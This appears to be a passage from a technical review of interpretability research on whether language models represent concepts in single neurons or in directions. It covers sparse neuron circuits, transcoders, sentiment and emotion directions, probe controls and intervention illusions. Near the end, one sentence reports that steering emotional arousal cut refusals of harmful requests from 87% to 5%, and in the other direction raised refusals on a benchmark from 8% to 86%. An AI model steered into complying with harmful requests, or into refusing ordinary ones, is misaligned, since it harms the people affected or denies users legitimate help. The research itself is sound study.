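About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both measures, which made the circuit as sparse as one built from sparse-autoencoder features. This count treats a neuron at two different words as two neurons, so there may be fewer distinct neurons. Other cells could replace the sentiment neuron almost completely, at least for a probe, but the completeness result here shows that the model itself had no working backup outside the group.

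Earlier comparisons had made neurons look far worse, partly because they treated the MLP's outputs as its neurons. Each MLP in Llama computes 14,336 neuron activations, then multiplies them by a matrix, the down-projection, to get the 4,096 outputs it adds to the residual stream. One active neuron changes nearly all of these outputs, so a circuit made of outputs needs a great many of them to preserve a single neuron's effect. When Arora and colleagues measured before the down-projection, their circuits shrank about a hundredfold. This fits the small native advantage that de Varda and colleagues found for residual-stream coordinates.

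The remaining gap came from how researchers choose the neurons. Testing each of the 459,000 neurons would take too long, so researchers estimate their influence from gradients. The usual method, Integrated Gradients, moves a neuron's activation in steps from its value on "The parent" to its value on "The parents" and averages the gradients along the way. These estimates are noisy in deep networks. Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which treats the attention weights, the normalisation factor and part of the activation function as constants for each sentence. RelP needs one gradient calculation instead of the ten in their version of Integrated Gradients. They used this simplified model only to rank neurons, and tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

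With the better ranking, neurons matched sparse-autoencoder features. Their poor reputation was therefore partly due to the search method, and failing to find a small circuit is weak evidence that none exists.

The task is narrow, however. The test sentences follow four templates, and the neurons outside the circuit keep their average activations, so they can still supply whatever the sentences have in common, such as that a verb comes next. The 200 neurons account only for the difference between singular and plural, which is one part of the prediction. But Arora and colleagues got similar results when they ranked neurons without matched pairs of sentences. In a separate case study on state capitals, they found small groups of neurons for intermediate steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by altering them.

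### Transcoders rediscover neurons

A transcoder is a second network that learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, using many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines what activates it, and a decoder direction, which determines what it adds to the output. Researchers train transcoders because they expect the features to be cleaner than neurons.

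Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, checked how many of these features are really neurons. They examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, and called a feature a "neuron feature" if both its directions closely matched those of the same neuron, usually with a cosine above 0.6 or 0.7. Neuron features were a minority in each transcoder but tended to be active far more often than other features. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, they made up from 58% of all feature activations in the smallest model to 83% in the largest. They were much rarer in early layers.

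Neuron features also recur across training runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B from different random starting points. In transcoders with 32,000 features, they found a close match in the other transcoder for about 94% of neuron features, compared with about 9% of other features. With a million features, the figures were 91% and about 1%. But neuron features accounted for only 13% to 25% of activations in these transcoders, so the "over half" result depends on how the transcoder was built.

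The rediscovery is good evidence that transcoders often fail to find a better set of units than the MLP's own neurons, but it doesn't show that those neurons match human concepts. An MLP's output is the sum of what its neurons add, so a transcoder that copied every neuron would reproduce the MLP exactly, whether or not the neurons meant anything to a person. Results on whether neurons match human concepts depend on how strongly a neuron fires.

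In these models, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two signs may respond to different things, so Shabalin and Piotrowski treated each sign as its own feature. They then ran an automated test of how easily examples that activate one feature can be told apart from examples that activate others. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features on their strongest activations, but noticeably worse on samples from the whole range of activations. Neuron features seem to benefit from this difference, since a typical one is active only about a third as often as its matching neuron.

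### A near-perfect score for the wrong neuron

Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared neurons and transcoder features as probes. Neurons did at least as well overall in all eight comparisons, but transcoders consistently did better on tasks that involved detecting a particular two-word phrase, or bigram, so the researchers built a larger test from 1,500 bigrams in web text.

The best neurons still scored very high, with a mean AUC of 0.988. AUC is the chance that a unit's activation is higher on a random example with the phrase than on a random example without it, so guessing would score 0.5. But when Shabalin and Piotrowski looked up the text that activated each chosen unit most strongly, transcoder features had fired on the target phrase for 75.6% of the bigrams, compared with close to 0% for neurons.

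Both results can be true because any particular bigram is rare. Suppose a bigram occurs once in every 100,000 positions and ordinary text resembles the test's negative examples. An AUC of 0.988 means that, on average, 1.2% of positions without the bigram activate the neuron more strongly than the bigram does. That is about 1,200 positions for each occurrence of the bigram, so the neuron's strongest activation will almost certainly be on something else.

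A neuron can therefore score almost perfectly on a probe without representing the concept in any useful sense. It may respond to just one word of the two-word phrase, or to a topic in which the phrase is common. The neuron for paper titles that also fired on section headings had the same problem, but much less severely.

The bigram check is strict because it considers only the single strongest example for each unit, and it doesn't show that the model lacks the information. In Pythia, the sum of three neurons identified "social security" even though each fired on many other things. The transcoders' 75.6% also doesn't prove that the model has a separate internal feature for each phrase. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they are uncertain about this because features without a matching neuron fit the MLP's own computation poorly.

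The one partial exception was Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which neurons passed the check for 20.1% of bigrams. Each layer of such a model has many separate MLPs, called experts, and a component called a router sends each token to a few of them. This gives the model far more neurons than an ordinary (dense) model that takes similar compute to run. Having more neurons does seem to help with fine-grained concepts, but most bigrams still had no matching neuron.

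### Is polysemanticity mostly generalisation?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata argues that most neurons that look polysemantic respond to related things. He calls the pattern recursive generalisation. During training, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its triggers were unrelated.

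Part of Cammarata's case comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier that supplied some of the best-known early examples of superposition. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network stored the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. He also retrained the network with architectural improvements that help deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but in the new version 99% to 100% were. Smaller versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had several specialised neurons. If a shortage of neurons forced networks to store unrelated features together, the smaller versions should have mixed cars with something else.

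For language models, Cammarata's evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Like Shabalin and Piotrowski, he treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He warns that the numbers depend on how weak an activation has to be before it is ignored and on what counts as a single thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also activates more weakly on other voyages and steam engines.

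*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for fairly clean MLP neurons. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLPs. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, that the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit, and that compression is more necessary in the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, that stream has 4,096 coordinates to carry the output of 459,000 neurons. She also cites work that split a model's weights into parts and found fewer active parts than neurons in the MLPs. If she is right, the toy models of superposition describe the residual stream better than they describe MLP neurons. The "social security" neurons look like a counterexample, at least in early layers.

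The best reply to Cammarata is that, even if his account of how neurons grow is right, a history linking "iy" to "do it yourself" doesn't make the neuron they share selective for either. Anyone who used it to detect "do it yourself" would still get false alarms from "iy". Nearly any two things are related in some way, so a count of neurons with one job depends heavily on how loose a relation the counter accepts. Cammarata answers that the exact count matters less than why things share a neuron. That is a fair point for someone who wants to understand a network, since related triggers are easier to anticipate than arbitrary ones, but false alarms are still a problem for someone who wants a detector, whatever their cause.

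A neuron can also seem cleaner when judged by its effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama that pushes the model towards the word "John" for two unrelated facts, the name of the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the name of the fourth Gospel's author. The neuron is polysemantic in what activates it but has a single effect on the output. They report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Studying a neuron's effect on the output helps explain how a model produces an answer, but the activation of the "John" neuron wouldn't show whether a text was about software or scripture.

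In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers chose neurons by both their triggers and their outputs, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. So some neurons are good enough to be practical detectors, even without labels.

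### How many neurons does a prediction need?

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical follow-up, reports that most neurons in the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have either a single role or one that clearly dominates, while some are genuinely polysemantic. Using written descriptions of the neurons, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. However, the comparison passages were random text, which rarely contains the near misses that would show a description to be too narrow or too broad.

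Tigges and colleagues also switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations at each token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. This supports their decision to concentrate on strong activations, where neurons are easiest to interpret. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models, with more mixed results. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, falling from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number they need at each token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

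This is an effective reply to the idea that models become easier to read as they grow, because someone explaining a prediction neuron by neuron would have twenty times as many neurons to explain. It doesn't test Cammarata's 90% estimate, since a model could use 286,000 neurons that each have one job. It does provide a comparison for the 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement, which separate two verb forms in simple sentences. Predicting ordinary text nearly as well as the whole model takes 286,000.

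inneratom-ai also found that the experts' neurons may owe some of their apparent cleanness to the router. A neuron that sees only certain tokens will look selective for them. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens into groups with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective as the router did. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where routing depends less on which token it is.

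testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that people wanted interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had tested. The choice of text matters for this goal because a survey of a neuron's strongest activations on ordinary text can easily miss its rare triggers, which matter most in those situations.

### Groups that share the work

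Arora and colleagues picked a behaviour and then looked for its neurons. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, instead grouped neurons without first choosing a behaviour. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts and recorded the five neurons in each layer with the largest estimated effect on the next token. They then linked neurons that appeared together more often than by chance, and divided the resulting network into communities of at most 128 neurons.

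They tested these communities on new prompts. A community passed if switching it off changed the prediction substantially, while switching off nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers changed it little. On 10.3% of the prompts, at least one community passed in at least one layer, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Only 3.3% of prompts had a community that passed across twelve or more layers at once. The true share could be higher, because the search looked only at the last token of each prompt and may have missed many behaviours.

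Most of the communities have quite specific functions. An AI model sorted them by function and labelled 42% as completing common phrases and about 20% as suppressing particular tokens. Communities for topics such as football or abstract algebra are closer to what people usually mean by a concept. They made up 9% of the communities and covered only 3% of the prompts that the classified communities explained.

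One community, made up of six neurons in six layers, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Without it, the model's top choice after "Diagnostic services play an" changed from "essential" to "crucial". Shilov and colleagues tried every combination of the six neurons, with almost all the other MLP neurons in those layers switched off. The table shows how far the model's next-token probabilities moved from the original, measured by KL divergence, where 0 means no change.

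| Neurons left on | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The layer-14 neuron and the layer-5 neuron | 0.07 |
| All except those two | 0.65 |
| The layer-14 neuron only | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer-14 neuron produces most of the effect by itself, so someone searching for an "an" neuron would probably find it and consider the search successful. Yet removing it makes almost no difference when the other five are present. None of the six is necessary on its own, but the group clearly is, so removing neurons only one at a time would wrongly suggest that none of them matters.

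The evidence from sparse circuits shows that small groups of neurons are causally used for particular behaviours, sometimes with little backup elsewhere, but it doesn't show that each concept has its own neuron. Some groups do depend on a single neuron. In a group that copies names from earlier in a text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. But that neuron helps the model copy many different names, so it supports an operation rather than representing a concept.

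Shabalin and Piotrowski studied an ordinary concept, red, by looking at how Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for it. In the layer they examined, they found three active neurons, but each also responded to things other than red. The transcoder features that responded only to red were mixtures of two to four neurons.

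## What do findings about directions show that findings about neurons do not?

The mixtures of neurons that Shabalin and Piotrowski found for red are directions, so a search over directions can find concepts that a search over neurons misses. But there are infinitely many directions, which makes it much easier to find one that fits by luck.

### How researchers find a direction

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) studied the closest counterpart to the sentiment neuron in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They used GPT-2 and Pythia transformers with 85 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They wrote short film reviews from a template, each calling the film something like "incredible" or "horrible", and saved the residual-stream vector at that adjective. Then they used five methods to look for a direction that represents sentiment.

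| Method | Direction | Needs labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Average positive vector minus average negative vector | Yes |
| k-means | From the centre of one cluster to the centre of the other, after sorting the vectors into two clusters | No |
| Principal components | The direction along which the vectors vary most | No |
| Logistic regression | The weights of a linear probe | Yes |
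| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | The direction whose alteration changes the model's output most | Yes |

Geiger and colleagues introduced DAS along with their rotated "and" network. DAS starts with a direction θ of length one. If a₊ and a₋ are the activation vectors for a positive and a negative review, DAS replaces a₊ with a₊ + (a₋·θ − a₊·θ)θ. The new vector has the negative review's value along θ and is otherwise the same as a₊. The model finishes its computation with this vector, and gradient descent adjusts θ to move the output further from words like "great" and towards words like "terrible".

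A difference of means and a probe can give different directions for the same concept. Suppose two units have activations (s + n, n), where s is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, and n is something unrelated that averages zero in both groups. The difference of means is (2, 0), which points along unit 1. But unit 1's activation is s + n, so n can distort an estimate of s from that unit. A probe with weights (1, −1) recovers s exactly, and its direction is 45 degrees away from the difference of means. The best direction for changing a concept can therefore differ from the best one for reading it.

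In the smallest GPT-2, the cosines between the five directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, while two random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.04. Tigges and colleagues conclude that all five approximate a single direction. The directions agree far more than they would by chance, but all five methods used the same adjectives, and at a cosine of 0.73, nearly half of one direction's squared length is perpendicular to the other.

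A more recent study shows that such comparisons can depend heavily on how the activations are processed. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) computed directions for eight emotions in two Qwen2.5 models and combined them into one pleasant-versus-unpleasant direction. In the smaller model, the cosine between this direction and a sentiment direction from labelled tweets was only 0.08. It rose to 0.72 after they removed the main component of the model's activations on neutral text, which accounted for 99.7% of the variation in those activations. Yet a probe that used the eight emotion directions did about equally well on tweets before and after the removal (88.7% and 88.0%).

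### Does the model use the sentiment direction?

Tigges and colleagues tested each direction in Pythia-1.4b by swapping its value between positive and negative texts and counting how often the model's prediction flipped. They fitted the directions on template reviews, then tested them on reviews with new adjectives and on 460 pairs of phrases from SST that the model had classified correctly. The table gives each method's result at its best layer.

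| Method | Template reviews flipped | SST phrases flipped |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Difference of means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| k-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Principal components | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random direction | 0% | 0.6% |

A direction fitted to a few dozen adjectives changed predictions on text written by people. But directions with similar cosines had quite different effects, and DAS flipped about three times as many SST phrases as any other method.

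The published version, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, also reports replications in Gemma, Qwen and StableLM models. Its main test measures how much a model relies on the direction when classifying sentiment. The researchers took SST sentences that Pythia-2.8b had classified correctly and replaced the value along the DAS direction with its average, at every word and in every layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On 2,000 longer IMDB reviews, the same procedure lowered accuracy from 100% to 57%.

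Nobody seems to have run this test on the sentiment neuron, so the evidence for the direction is stronger on this point. But the random control is slightly too weak, because removing a direction along which activations vary a lot changes them more than removing a random direction does.

When Khan and colleagues removed the seven-dimensional space that their emotion directions span, accuracy on tweets fell by more than nine points in both models. Removing random seven-dimensional spaces lowered accuracy by less than one point, but it also changed the activations much less, so they scaled down the emotion removal until it changed the activations by the same amount. Accuracy then fell only 2.4 points more than with a random space in the smaller model and 1.1 points more in the larger one. On SST, the extra losses were 0.7 and 0.6 points, and neither was statistically significant after correction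 for the number of tests.

The matched comparison probably understates how much the models rely on the emotion component. The reported sizes imply that it removed only about 40% of the component in the smaller model and 20% in the larger, and a component that shrinks by 20% is still easy to read. The true reliance probably lies between the matched and unmatched figures.

### Sentiment at commas and names

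Researchers also used the direction to find where the model stores sentiment as it reads. In one test story from *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, Carl hates parties, Jack loves them, and the model has to predict whether Jack feels excited or nervous about an invitation. The researchers replaced the information that attention passes on from chosen words with information from a version of the story with the preferences reversed.

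Replacing it at the phrases about parties reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 38%. Replacing it only at the commas and full stops reduced it by 37%, although punctuation has no sentiment of its own. When 22 tokens of irrelevant text followed each preference, the full stops had 15% more effect than the phrases. Tigges and colleagues also found attention heads that write sentiment to the character's name when the name appears again near the end.

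The sentiment neuron's value also jumped at full stops, but that neuron was in an LSTM, which has to carry everything forward in its running state. A transformer can look back at the original words, so it is more surprising that it stores summaries at punctuation.

On SST, removing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy from 100% to 82%. Replacing the entire comma vector with an average one lowered it by 19 points, only one more. Nearly all the information at commas that the model uses for this task therefore seems to lie along that one direction.

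### What directions gain

Rotating a model's activations doesn't change the scores that the difference of means, principal components, k-means or an ordinary linear probe give each text. So whether these methods find a concept doesn't depend on whether Adam or an activation function has aligned it with a neuron. Tigges and colleagues found sentiment directions spread over many residual-stream coordinates, which fits de Varda and colleagues' tests, where learned rotations did much better than native axes.

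Concepts within one model may also differ in how many coordinates they involve. In *Lost in Activations*, Singh, De Clercq and Lefever (2026) examined the 768 residual-stream coordinates of a multilingual transformer they had trained to classify emotions. Joy involved moderate activity in many coordinates, while sadness produced sharp spikes in a few. Someone looking for single units would probably report a sadness neuron but no joy neuron, even if the model could detect both equally well. The result is only suggestive, because the model classified emotions poorly and the researchers didn't alter any coordinates.

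Directions also make large surveys practical. For *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about 171 emotions and computed a direction for each emotion from the average activations. They then steered the model with some of these directions by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model ran. They asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to give each activity a chess-style rating. Steering with the "blissful" direction raised the ratings of the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by an average of 303.

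### Why a perfect fit can mean nothing

A search for a neuron chooses among d candidates, one for each coordinate. A direction can point anywhere, and Cover's theorem, from 1965, gives the amount of freedom this adds. Take N points in d dimensions in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. The number of ways to split them into two labelled groups with a hyperplane through the origin is

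C(N, d) = 2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)]

where the terms on the right are binomial coefficients. When N is no greater than d, this equals 2ᴺ, which is every possible labelling. The reason is simple. If the rows of X are the points and y is any list of labels, each 1 or −1, then Xw = y is a set of N independent equations in d unknowns, so it has a solution w. Even with N = 2d, a hyperplane can produce exactly half of all labellings.

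Some of the sentiment directions were derived from 60 adjectives. Because the smallest GPT-2 has far more coordinates than that (768), some direction would separate the adjectives perfectly even if their labels were assigned by coin toss. A single neuron with a cut-off can produce at most 2 × 60 = 120 labellings of 60 examples, so all 768 neurons together can produce at most 92,160 of the 2⁶⁰ possible labellings. The chance that any of them would fit random labels perfectly is less than one in ten trillion.

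This advantage of neurons disappears when there are very few labels. With 11 random labels, each neuron has about a 1% chance of fitting them perfectly, so we would expect about 44 of 4,096 unrelated neurons to do so.

The evidence for a sentiment direction therefore has to come from new examples, or from methods that don't fit labels. In *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, a direction found with k-means, which uses no labels, classified every held-out adjective correctly in the first ten layers tested of the smallest GPT-2. In the same layers, its accuracy fell to between 50% and 84% on sentences whose sentiment came from an adverb.

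Newer work has the same problem with small samples. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) fitted one direction to the valence (pleasantness) of 27 emotions and another to their arousal (intensity). In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlations with the ratings used for fitting were 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. With 27 points in 4,096 dimensions, an unrestricted fit could match any ratings, though they limited this by using only the main components and penalising large weights. The correlations with people's ratings of 44,728 words were lower, at 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. The valence result is good evidence but the arousal result is weak, although arousal is also harder to judge from a word without context.

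### Controls for probes

Held-out examples don't catch every false success. If the same words appear in the training and test sets, a probe can memorise a label for each word. Hewitt and Liang's check with random labels, which Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) use in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measures this by giving each distinct word one random label. The control probe can learn those labels only by memorising. If a probe for parts of speech scores 95% and its control scores 90%, only the 5-point difference is evidence for the concept. (Hewitt and Liang call this difference "selectivity", but it isn't the property of responding to little besides the concept.)

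Wang and colleagues tested whether the model itself depends on the directions that probes find. For 12 linguistic properties in Pythia-1B, they measured how sensitive the model's prediction error was to changes along each probe's directions. After the first few dozen training steps, the error was more sensitive to changes along the real probes' directions than along the control probes' in 90% of their measurements. Probe directions therefore tend to matter for prediction, although this doesn't show that the model uses them for the property the probe was trained on.

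Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used a different control, one without a language model. Static word vectors give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. Averaging these vectors over a story ignores word order and context. On stories that convey one of 12 emotions without naming it, directions in these averages separated each emotion from the rest with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. Another model wrote the stories using Sofroniew and colleagues' method, so this isn't a direct comparison with Claude. Still, the result shows that reading an emotion from a model's activations is weak evidence that the model has done more than register the vocabulary.

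Some of the Claude results are harder to explain this way. In one test, the prompts differed only in how much Tylenol the user reported taking. In later layers, the "terrified" direction was more active when the dose was dangerous. Barenholtz accepts that averaged word vectors can't test this case or the steering results.

### When an intervention creates the effect

Changing a model's behaviour by intervening on a direction is usually better evidence than a probe that the model uses that direction, but it can mislead too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how swapping values along a direction can change behaviour even when the model doesn't use that direction.

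Suppose a layer has two coordinates, and the model's output depends only on the second. Prompt A gives (1, 0) and prompt B gives (−1, 0). The first coordinate distinguishes the prompts but has no effect, and the second could have an effect but is always 0. Now copy A's value along v = (1, 1)/√2 into B. The values along v are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so B becomes

(−1, 0) + (2/√2) × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

and the output changes. It looks as though v held the difference between A and B, but the intervention has switched on a route that neither prompt uses. Replacing the value along v with its average isn't safe either. It turns B into (−0.5, 0.5), which also changes the output.

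Makelov and colleagues found a real case of this in a task where the model has to work out which of two people receives something. They used DAS to find a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to hold the position of a name, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They suggest that the same effect explains why researchers can edit a fact into a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

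Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include developers of DAS, replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers explanations that most people would accept. A calculation supports part of their reply. Each MLP in Llama 3.1 8B turns 14,336 neuron activations into 4,096 outputs, so at least 10,240 dimensions of the neuron space have no effect on the output. On average, at least 71% of the squared length of a single neuron's axis lies in those dimensions. A large disconnected part is therefore normal, even for a neuron. The important test is whether the connected part already differs between the prompts. In the example it doesn't, so swapping that part alone changes nothing, which reveals the illusion.

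Makelov and colleagues don't reject the method. They used it to find a direction for the same name position in the residual stream, confirmed it with further experiments, and argue that illusions are less likely there. This makes the sentiment result more credible, since its directions are also in the residual stream and resemble those found by simpler methods. But DAS's much larger effect on SST phrases could come from finding the model's own direction more accurately, from activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use, or from both.

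### Can one concept need several directions?

Tigges and colleagues ask whether they found one universal sentiment direction or only the main component of several narrower ones. Their test gives little evidence that more directions help. DAS flipped 53.5% of SST phrases when it could alter one dimension, 49.0% with two and 39.4% with three. But the extra dimensions may have fitted quirks of the template reviews used for training, so more varied training data could give a different result.

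Emotion seems to need at least two dimensions. Anger and sadness are both unpleasant, so a valence direction barely distinguishes them, but anger is higher in arousal. When Sun and colleagues plotted the directions for 27 emotions by valence and arousal, they formed a rough circle, as people's ratings of emotions do. Steering partly supports treating valence and arousal as two concepts with one direction each. Changing arousal had almost no effect on the valence of the text, but changing valence in either direction made the text more intense.

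A harder problem is that a direction found in one context may not detect the same concept in another. Sofroniew and colleagues compared how Claude represents the speaker's emotion with how it represents the other participant's emotion in the same conversation. For a given emotion, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, although the 171 emotions were arranged almost identically relative to each other in both cases. A fear direction from one case would therefore be almost useless for detecting fear in the other. This was true whether the speaker was the user or the assistant.

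### Sufficient and used, but not isolated

The sentiment direction predicts sentiment fairly well, and the models appear to use it, but isolation also requires it to be selective and exclusive. Tigges and colleagues checked what the direction responds to in ordinary web text. Words at its extremes were mostly positive or negative, but a wide range in the middle contained neutral words, which they attribute to superposition. Even a small overlap between features can have this effect. If the directions of two features have a cosine of 0.1 and the second feature is ten times as strong as the first usually is, the reading along the first direction will match the first feature's usual strength even when that feature is absent.

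Sofroniew and colleagues found a clearer failure in a probe they trained to detect emotions that a character might be hiding. Across five kinds of dialogue, its accuracy on held-out examples ranged from 39% to 83%, where chance among the 15 emotions is about 7%. But the passages in ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content.

Altering a direction can also affect more than the concept it represents. When Sun and colleagues strongly raised emotional arousal, refusals on a benchmark of harmful requests fell from 87% to 5%. Lowering it raised refusals on another benchmark from 8% to 86%. They suggest this happens because words typical of refusals, such as "sorry", differ in valence and arousal from words typical of compliance.

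Whether a direction is exclusive can depend on the method used to find it. In the earlier example, where two units hold (s + n, n), the probe's direction (1, −1) recovers sentiment perfectly and ignores n. But removing it leaves the value along (1, 1), which is proportional to s + 2n and so still carries some information about sentiment. Removing the difference of means, (1, 0), leaves only n. That direction is exclusive but also responds to n, so neither direction isolates sentiment, and no other direction in this network does either.

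Sentiment can also remain at other positions. Khan and colleagues removed the emotion space in one layer and only at the words of the tweet, and both models still classified about 78% of tweets correctly. Earlier layers may already have copied the sentiment to later positions, and directions outside the emotion space may also have carried it. With Pythia-2.8b, accuracy on SST was still 12 points above chance even though the removal covered every position and layer.

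## Does a concept on one axis need fewer labels than a concept along a direction?

Radford and colleagues had a mathematical reason to think that a few labels could be enough. They reasoned that their L1 penalty succeeded because most of a language model's units are irrelevant to any one task, a situation in which L1 penalties are known to help. They cited a theorem from *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, in which Ng (2004) also proved a less favorable result for learners that don't favor any particular axes.

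### Two theorems about irrelevant features

Ng proved that when only a few of a logistic regression's d features matter, training with an L1 penalty can do nearly as well as the best predictor using those few features, and the number of labels sufficient for this grows only with the logarithm of d. Increasing d from a thousand to a million doubles that number.

The logarithm comes from counting how many different predictors the learner must choose among. If the absolute weights sum to at most B, then on any given sample, at most about (2d + 1)^(B²/ε²) weightings are needed to approximate every allowed weighting to within ε. The number of labels needed depends on the logarithm of that count, which is (B²/ε²) × log(2d + 1).

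Ng's other theorem concerns rotation-invariant learners, whose predictions never change when the training examples and the test example are all rotated in the same way. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty (on the sum of squared weights) is rotation-invariant because rotating the weights along with the examples changes neither the scores nor that sum. Support vector machines with the usual kernels are also rotation-invariant. Ng proved that for any such learner, there is a problem in which a simple cut-off on one feature determines the label, but the learner still needs a number of labels at least proportional to d.

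The proof uses an earlier result that, for any learner, some linear classification problem in d dimensions needs about d/ε labels to reach an error rate of ε. The correct labels in that problem depend on one direction. If the data is rotated so that this direction lies along the first axis, only the first feature matters. But a rotation-invariant learner makes the same predictions as before, so it needs just as many labels.

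Ng also ran simulations with 100 labels and up to 1,000 features, only one of which mattered. The error rate stayed low with an L1 penalty but rose towards 50%, the rate expected from guessing, with an L2 penalty. The results were similar with three relevant features, and with features whose relevance fell off exponentially. In all these simulations, though, the relevant information lay on or close to the axes, which is the case that suits an L1 penalty.

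The theorem is consistent with Radford and colleagues' results, but it can't explain why their probe needed only 11 labels, on average, to match a convolutional network. It describes how the number of labels grows, and the constants in the proof are huge. Even with B = 1, guaranteeing a loss within 0.1 of the best takes more than 200,000 labels. The theorem for rotation-invariant learners applies to the worst possible arrangement of the data, but a real network's activations may be much easier to learn from.

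### An example with 4,096 units

A made-up example with more realistic numbers has 4,096 independent units, each with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. Unit 1 averages s = 1.43 on favourable reviews and −1.43 on unfavourable ones, while the other units average zero on both. A cut-off at zero on unit 1 classifies a review correctly with probability Φ(1.43) = 92.4%, where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. This is close to the sentiment neuron's accuracy on film reviews.

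One learner looks for a single good unit. It codes favourable reviews as 1 and unfavourable ones as −1, multiplies each unit's activation by the label, and averages the products over its n labelled reviews. It picks the unit whose average is furthest from zero. Unit 1's average will be near 1.43 and the others' near 0, and each average has a standard deviation of 1/√n.

With 7 labels, that standard deviation is 0.38. The largest of the 4,095 irrelevant averages is typically about 1.42, so the learner finds the right unit about half the time. With 16 labels, the largest irrelevant average is typically 0.94, and the learner succeeds about 97% of the time. Adding units barely raises the number of labels needed, because the chance that an irrelevant average exceeds some value t falls roughly as exp(−nt²/2), where n is the number of labels. Doubling the number of units to 8,192 requires less than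 one extra label.

Another learner uses a difference of means. Its weights are the same 4,096 averages, but it keeps all of them. The weight on unit 1 is about s, and each of the others is pure noise with variance 1/n, so the squared length of the weight vector is about s² + d/n. On a new favourable review, the score w·h has a mean of about s² and a standard deviation equal to the length of w. The accuracy is therefore about

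Φ(s² / √(s² + d/n)) = Φ(s / √(1 + d/(ns²)))

With 16 labels and d = 4,096, the fraction d/(ns²) is about 125, and the accuracy is Φ(0.127), or 55%. Unit 1 has by far the largest typical weight, but the small errors from the other 4,095 units together outweigh it. For this learner, the number of labels needed to reach 90% grows in proportion to d, at about two labels per unit.

### Rotating the example

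A random rotation of the activations puts the concept along a direction that involves every unit, and each unit's class means are then typically only about ±0.02. Even the best unit has means of about ±0.085 against noise of 1, so it gets 53% right however many labels the learner has. The difference of means rotates with the data, so it gives every review the same score as before.

| Learner | Accuracy with 16 labels | After rotation | Labels for 90% accuracy | After rotation |
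|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks one unit | 91% | 50% | about 15 | impossible |
| Difference of means | 55% | 55% | about 8,200 | about 8,200 |

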